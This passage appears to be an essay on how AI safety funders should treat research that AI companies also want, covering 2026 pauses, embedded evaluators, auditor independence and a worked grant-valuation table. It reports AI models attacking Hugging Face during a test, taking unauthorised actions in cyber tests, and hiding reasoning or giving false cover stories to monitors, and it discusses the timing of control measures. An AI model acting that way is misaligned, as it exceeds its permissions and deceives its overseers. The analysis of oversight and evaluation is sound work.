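Anthropic, by contrast, said in August that it didn't need to pause because its safeguards were good enough. Both companies were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither was stopping. Both were also preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. In September, Fortune (2026) reported the more pessimistic view that companies keep building AI they can't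 reliably align because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

When one company is cautious, its customers may also go to a competitor. Early in 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) concluded that when one company refuses something on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. A fix that lets the cautious company return may then have more effect on which model customers use than on how soon they use one.

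By November, safety problems seemed to be holding back more than one model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released but had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

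OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The delay is better evidence than the companies' statements about what they might do. Within about a week, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

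This evidence supports Dai's premise for severe problems at the two leading companies in late 2026. It supports the premise much less for milder problems or for companies that worry less about safety.

### Holding a model back doesn't stop its use

Mills also reported a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic warned, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since unreleased models carried it out. Anthropic's staff used an unreleased model, known as Model 2, heavily for coding, running agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

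This weakens the argument against fixing visible problems. If a company already uses a dangerous model every day, a better way to control it protects people from a risk they already face. One reader of Dai's post similarly argued that a catastrophe could begin while a company was testing or even training a model. Earlier release would still add risks, because millions of people could misuse the model or give it access to their accounts. A funder needs to compare the two effects, and which is larger depends on how much of the danger comes from public use.

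The 2026 cases also show that visible problems can be deep. The companies were worried about whether anyone could control their strongest models, which is close to the central problem of AI safety. Under Dai's argument, solving it might do more harm than good if enough hidden problems remained. But he compared visible and hidden problems on the assumption that they were equally easy to work on, and the critic who mentioned the model specification thought they rarely were. Researchers can experiment on failures that models already show, so safety work may be most productive just before AI becomes dangerous, when many of the worst problems are visible. The critic admitted that these problems will also be less neglected by then.

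Another participant suggested a compromise, based on a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Researchers can choose problems that companies can't see yet but will probably recognise by the time they are about to release very powerful AI. The solutions will be ready when companies look for them. Research on control roughly followed this pattern. This approach may not help with the philosophical problems on Dai's list, which leaders might never recognise.

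### Do visible failures make people more careful?

Fixing a visible problem could also do harm by removing a warning. The forum contributor who modelled how companies divide their money between safety and capabilities argued this in the same 2026 post. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risks, which leads to more safety effort. That effort prevents failures, and then people worry less and put in less effort. The contributor compared this to a thermostat, which turns the heating down as a room warms up.

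If a funder pays for work that prevents failures, other people have fewer reasons to worry and cut their own efforts. Let *R* be how many dollars of safety effort other people would add in response to the failures that one dollar of safety effort prevents. The thermostat then gives:

rise in total safety effort per grant dollar = 1 ÷ (1 + *R*)

If *R* is 4, a $10 million grant leads others to spend $8 million less, so total effort rises by only $2 million. This can happen even if no company would have done the funded work itself, because companies and governments cut back when they see less danger. In the contributor's other model, a company saves money because it no longer needs to buy the same research.

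The formula never gives a negative number, so the thermostat can show that a grant is mostly wasted but not that it is harmful. The contributor's argument for harm also assumes that ordinary safety effort won't be enough once AIs can take over the world, and that only a very frightening incident would persuade governments to agree on a treaty in time. If so, work that prevents the incident could increase the danger. The contributor called such work only "a bit harmful", because without it, small failures may prompt companies to do the same work later, which would prevent the large incident anyway.

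The events of 2026 fit the first half of the cycle, in which failures lead to effort. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) wrote that OpenAI had moved resources towards safety. We have less evidence that effort falls again when failures stop. Staff, monitoring systems and laws usually outlast the scare that produced them, and each one that lasts makes *R* smaller.

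An incident also doesn't spread awareness by itself. A friend who advises politicians in Germany told the contributor that they were often shocked when someone explained the Hugging Face attack to them in detail. They had not understood it before then. More explanation may therefore do as much good as more incidents, without hurting anyone. The contributor recommended funding political advocacy partly for this reason.

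### When a failure is no longer a warning

The argument depends on people surviving the failure and learning from it. The contributor accepted this and divided the future into three stages. In the first, AIs are too weak to take over even if nobody restrains them, so people can survive failures and learn from them. In the second, AIs could take over unless people restrain them, so companies need good controls, and the useful warnings are takeover attempts that those controls catch. In the third, no control can hold the AIs, and poor safety leads to a takeover instead of a warning.

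The contributor therefore tentatively suggested that companies shouldn't use control techniques yet, although researchers could develop them in secret. This would require very good timing, but nobody knows exactly when AIs will become able to take over, and the contributor was unsure how long companies would need to install the controls. A company that started six months too late would have no protection for those six months, while one that started six months too early would lose some warnings. Since a takeover would be permanent, even a small chance of being late should outweigh the lost warnings.

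Failures may also stop being visible before the danger ends. According to Mills, researchers said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given false "cover stories" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If people respond only to the failures they see, such models would lead them to relax while the danger remained. This is a reason to fund tools that reveal failures. The warning argument mostly supports such tools, since it counts only against work that makes failures less frequent or less noticeable. Many projects that companies want, such as tests for deception, make failures easier to notice.

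### The case for fixing present problems

People have similarly complained that RLHF hides a model's problems instead of solving them. One reader of Dai's post worried more about this than about AI being released sooner. The reader thought that progress on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and that RLHF is the main example.

Christiano had answered several versions of this complaint in his 2023 defence of RLHF. He accepted that training on people's ratings can hide a fault without fixing it, because some bad behaviour looks fine to the raters. But he argued that researchers who want to study the fault can still train a model without RLHF. They can also deliberately use weak evaluators and have stronger ones check the results, which shows how a model learns to mislead its evaluators. He thought RLHF made realistic examples of such failures easier to produce.

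He also doubted that companies would look for deeper solutions if RLHF weren't available. He expected them to use RLHF later or patch the obvious faults in cruder ways. He wrote that the complaint relies on an "unreasonably optimistic model" of how superficial problems push people towards deep fixes. OpenAI's response in 2026 partly supports him. During its August pause, the company mostly strengthened the barriers around its models and monitored more of what they did. But it also kept its largest run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, so a severe enough failure can lead a company to do more than patch the obvious faults.

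Christiano also replied that delay lets people underestimate AI for longer, which makes progress more abrupt when they notice. He would therefore rather see the first AI that transforms society come from a $10 billion training run than from a $1 billion one. After the cheaper run, companies could soon afford one ten times as large, and society would have little time to adjust. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, which would make time gained earlier less valuable.

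The situation Mills described has some of this danger. Companies were improving models that the public couldn't use, so the gap between what AI could do and what most people had experienced was growing, and a sudden release would close it all at once. But the companies' own researchers could study the strongest models during the delay, which is when Christiano expects safety work to be most useful. His argument is therefore weaker against delays that safety researchers can use than against delays that keep everyone ignorant. It is also weak against a delay of a few weeks, which is too short for much unused capability to build up.

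Christiano compared slowing AI down by making it less useful to lobbying against a simpler tax code so that people will hate taxes more. Someone who wants lower taxes might gain, but everyone else has to fill in worse forms. In AI, the harm to others can be much greater. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. In cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models from the two companies took 19 unauthorised actions, Axios reported, including trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. A funder who leaves a known fault unfixed for its value as a warning is relying on harm to people like these to prompt a political response that may never come.

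Researchers can often show that a system is dangerous before it harms anyone. For example, OpenAI slowed Astra's development because of its own test results, before Astra had attacked anyone. One reader of Dai's post pointed out that published studies in which attackers keep defeating a model's defences can also strengthen the case for caution, even though the studies address a problem that every company wants solved.

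## When should a funder pay for work that companies also want?

By late 2026, AI companies wanted so much safety research that a funder who avoided all of it had less and less left to support. A company that wants some research may do a narrower version of it, keep the results secret or start too late. Other research is much less useful if a company pays for it, because people need to know that the researchers were free to disagree with the company. In these cases, a grant can make a large difference even if companies want the research very much.

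Outside evaluation, in which people who don't work for an AI company test its models and safeguards, can go wrong in all of these ways.

### What companies leave out

For years, companies have wanted outsiders to test their models, but only in certain ways. OpenAI has supported independent pre-release testing since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. They also miss dangers that depend on the company as much as on the model, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every internal use of the model.

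In February and March 2026, METR ran a broader pilot, assessing the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models for this work, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Donations fund METR, so a donor who had ruled out evaluation because companies already arranged some of it would have refused to support this pilot, which took place four months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

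Companies also tend to want work that addresses the latest visible failure. In December 2026, six of them agreed to announce a process for controls that would stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's models had gotten into systems this way in July. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine the training and monitoring meant to keep them, or their successors, under control, which is a less obvious problem.

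Even excellent company research may help nobody else if it goes unpublished. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Another reason to fund outside work is variety. Delaney and colleagues suggest that funders back research that takes different approaches from the companies' own, so that there are other defences if the companies' preferred approach fails. By that reasoning, a second team working on the same problem isn't always duplicating the first team's work.

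### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can make them remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but it can't veto publication, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

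Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) from publishing their assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing. The change in terms matters to a donor because a grant to an evaluator who can't publish may only buy free advice for a company.

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse what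 happens inside models during training.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it hadn't approved in advance.

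According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the assessors can publish, but OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. The public won't see the full report, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will.

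*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI also can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

METR's first reports under Anthropic's new terms give a better idea of how useful these rights are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. The cuts therefore reduced the report's capability externality, but they also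 mean readers have to take more of its reasoning on trust.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own staff might have reached the same view, but would probably have found it harder to publish.

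### Who should pay the auditor?

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

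If companies are going to pay for audits, donors might reasonably spend their money on something else. The sums involved support this. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in having Accenture evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year. In late 2025, METR (2025) told potential donors that each of its main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's yearly share.

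But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of its coding tool. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients and may well meet that standard, but it still has a lot of business to lose. Anthropic said the money should come from a shared pool or from government, and that it was paying directly because neither exists yet.

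METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs and workspace. Somebody else therefore has to pay the evaluators' salaries. A company could easily afford to, but the evaluators would then lose some of the independence that makes their work valuable.

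Company demand can make donations for evaluation work more useful. Money alone couldn't get evaluators into companies that didn't want them. Now that companies are letting them in, a donor who pays for ten more evaluators may get ten people with real access. But those evaluators may cost more than before, since companies with end-of-year deadlines will be trying to hire them too.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who pays an auditor. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, but they chose and paid their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues arranged for some factories to get a randomly chosen auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their readings. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted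 less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the pay alone mattered. Smoke is also much easier to measure than whether an AI has hidden aims.

Donations don't solve every problem of independence. Gyges (2026) asked *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thought that METR was too small for the job, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

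Anthropic gave up its veto a month after Gyges wrote this, which partly answers the complaint about authority. METR can now publish an unwelcome conclusion, but it still can't make Anthropic do anything. A larger grant to METR would help with its size but not with its social ties. A donor worried about social ties could pay a second group, with staff from different circles, to repeat some of the work.

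Even an independent auditor needs to know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that people were discussing audits of AI companies before the science was ready. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. If Cotra is right, a company that has to hire an auditor within weeks will probably pay for checks that people already know how to do.

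Better audit methods would help every company, auditor and regulator, so none of them has much reason to pay the whole cost, and a deadline doesn't change that. A donor could leave routine audits to the companies and pay for the research that would make them informative. A small grant could also help set up the shared pool that Anthropic says it would prefer. If companies paid into the pool but didn't choose the auditors, a few million dollars from donors could change how companies spend hundreds of millions.

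### Start-ups that sell safety

Some researchers sell safety work to companies instead of asking for grants. Apart, which runs safety research hackathons, argued for this in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*. It put investment in AI development at more than $67 billion a year and spending on AI safety at $250 million. It said start-ups could narrow the gap by selling things like monitoring software, audits and tools that explain a model's decisions.

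A reader objected that the $67 billion must already include a lot of spending on reliability, security and monitoring. The reply accepted this and said the main point was that safety researchers make too little use of commercial markets. But start-ups will find customers most easily for the kinds of safety that companies already spend money on, and those are also where a donor has the least to add.

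A start-up's revenue shows that customers would rather buy its product than build it or do without, which is stronger evidence of demand than companies' survey answers. The revenue also shows that the start-up has avoided the problem Arrow described, since it can sell a working service without first revealing how it works.

Revenue doesn't measure how much safer the customers' models became, or what the customers would otherwise have done. Suppose a start-up sells a monitoring system to five AI developers for a total of $3 million a year. If each developer would have built something similar within three months, the start-up has mostly saved them some work. If they would have gone without monitoring for three years, the benefit to everyone else, which doesn't appear in the start-up's accounts, could be worth far more than $3 million.

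Customers also influence what a start-up works on next. Apart warned founders that if their financial incentives don't match their safety aims, their research will probably drift in a less useful direction. It advised them to take investment late and keep control of the company, because "investors invest for profit". It also advised them not to grow quickly until they had fixed any such mismatch and had a product that people clearly wanted.

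Goodfire's work for OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell which way a start-up is drifting. Its assessment covers monitoring, debugging and alignment during training, and is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, but was glad OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. He also cited a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

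An offer of that size would be strong evidence of commercial demand, but it wouldn't show whether the buyer wanted the tools for safety, since the same tools could help a developer catch a deceptive model or train a more capable one. If OpenAI bought such a company, OpenAI's competitors might lose access to the tools, and fewer models would then be made safer.

Investors can replace grants where customers will pay for the work, and they can provide far more money. They have little reason to pay a start-up to publish a method that its rivals could copy, or to study a danger that no customer has noticed. A start-up that earns most of its revenue from one AI company would also fail Anthropic's test of financial independence if it evaluated that company. Apollo Research, which evaluates models and offers a tool called Watcher, would have to manage this conflict of interest if the companies it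 assesses became important customers.

A donor who can't tell whether investors would fund a start-up could buy shares in it instead of giving it a grant. If companies want the product, the donor gets money back to spend on work that companies don't want. If the product fails, the donor loses no more than the grant would have cost. But owning shares gives the donor a reason to prefer profitable research.

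### Questions to ask of a proposal

A funder could replace the rule against work that companies would pay for with these questions:

1. How many days of AI progress would companies gain for each year they had the result early?
2. How much earlier would companies get it because of the grant?
3. Would safety researchers and the public gain more time than companies do?
4. What would companies do with the money, chips and staff that the grant saved them?
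5. If a company did the work itself, how would its version differ?

Commercial demand helps with the second and fourth questions. It gives some information about the first, and almost none about the others.

Suppose a funder receives two proposals for $4 million each. The first is for a published method that outside auditors could use to test whether an AI agent inside a company could do serious harm without being caught. The second is for a way to train models on human preferences with half as many human judgements. Companies would pay for both, so the simple rule rejects both. The answers in the table are invented and use the units of the head-start model.

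| | Outside audit method | More efficient preference training |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress gained per year of use | 1 day | 15 days |
| Companies' head start | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| Safety progress per year of use | 20 units | 5 units |
| Safety head start | 3 years for a public method | 10 weeks |
| What companies save | About $5 million, enough for less than an hour of progress | A product team's time, which goes to its next improvement |
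| Company's own version | Private, and worth only 8 units a year | Much the same |
| Net value | 39 units | −5 units |

For the first six months, nobody else has an audit method, so the grant produces 10 units. Companies then develop private methods worth 8 units a year. The public method is still worth 12 units a year more, and nobody else would publish an equally good one for another two and a half years, so the grant produces a further 30 units. The estimate also includes a day of added AI progress per year, because companies that can check their safeguards faster may also resume training faster. If each day cancels out two units of safety progress, the half day of acceleration subtracts one unit, leaving 39 of the 40 units. The savings make almost no difference.

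If the same $4 million would produce 15 units elsewhere, the audit method is the better use of the money. A funder who assumed that the companies' private methods would be just as good would count only the first six months, value the grant at 9 units, and turn it down.

The answer depends heavily on how much the company's version would differ. If the private methods were worth 18 units a year instead of 8, the grant would be worth about 14 units, slightly less than the alternative. So the funder should find out what the companies' auditors will be able to see and publish before worrying about small capability effects. A funder with more money than it can place should be less strict about requiring 15 units. In 2026, one large funder said that hiring one grantmaker too few usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year.

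The simple rule gives the right answer for preference training, but because the acceleration outweighs the safety benefit, not because the work would happen anyway. Each year of use produces 5 units of safety and 15 days of acceleration, which cancels 30 units, for a net loss of 25 units a year. The total loss is only 5 units because the head start is short. The grant would be justified on safety grounds only if safety researchers gained more than 14 months from it while companies gained only ten weeks. That seems unlikely for a method that companies are already developing and sometimes publish.

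If companies would otherwise take two years to find the team's idea, the grant would do ten times as much harm. Yet a funder who looked only at what companies pay for today would see no objection to it.
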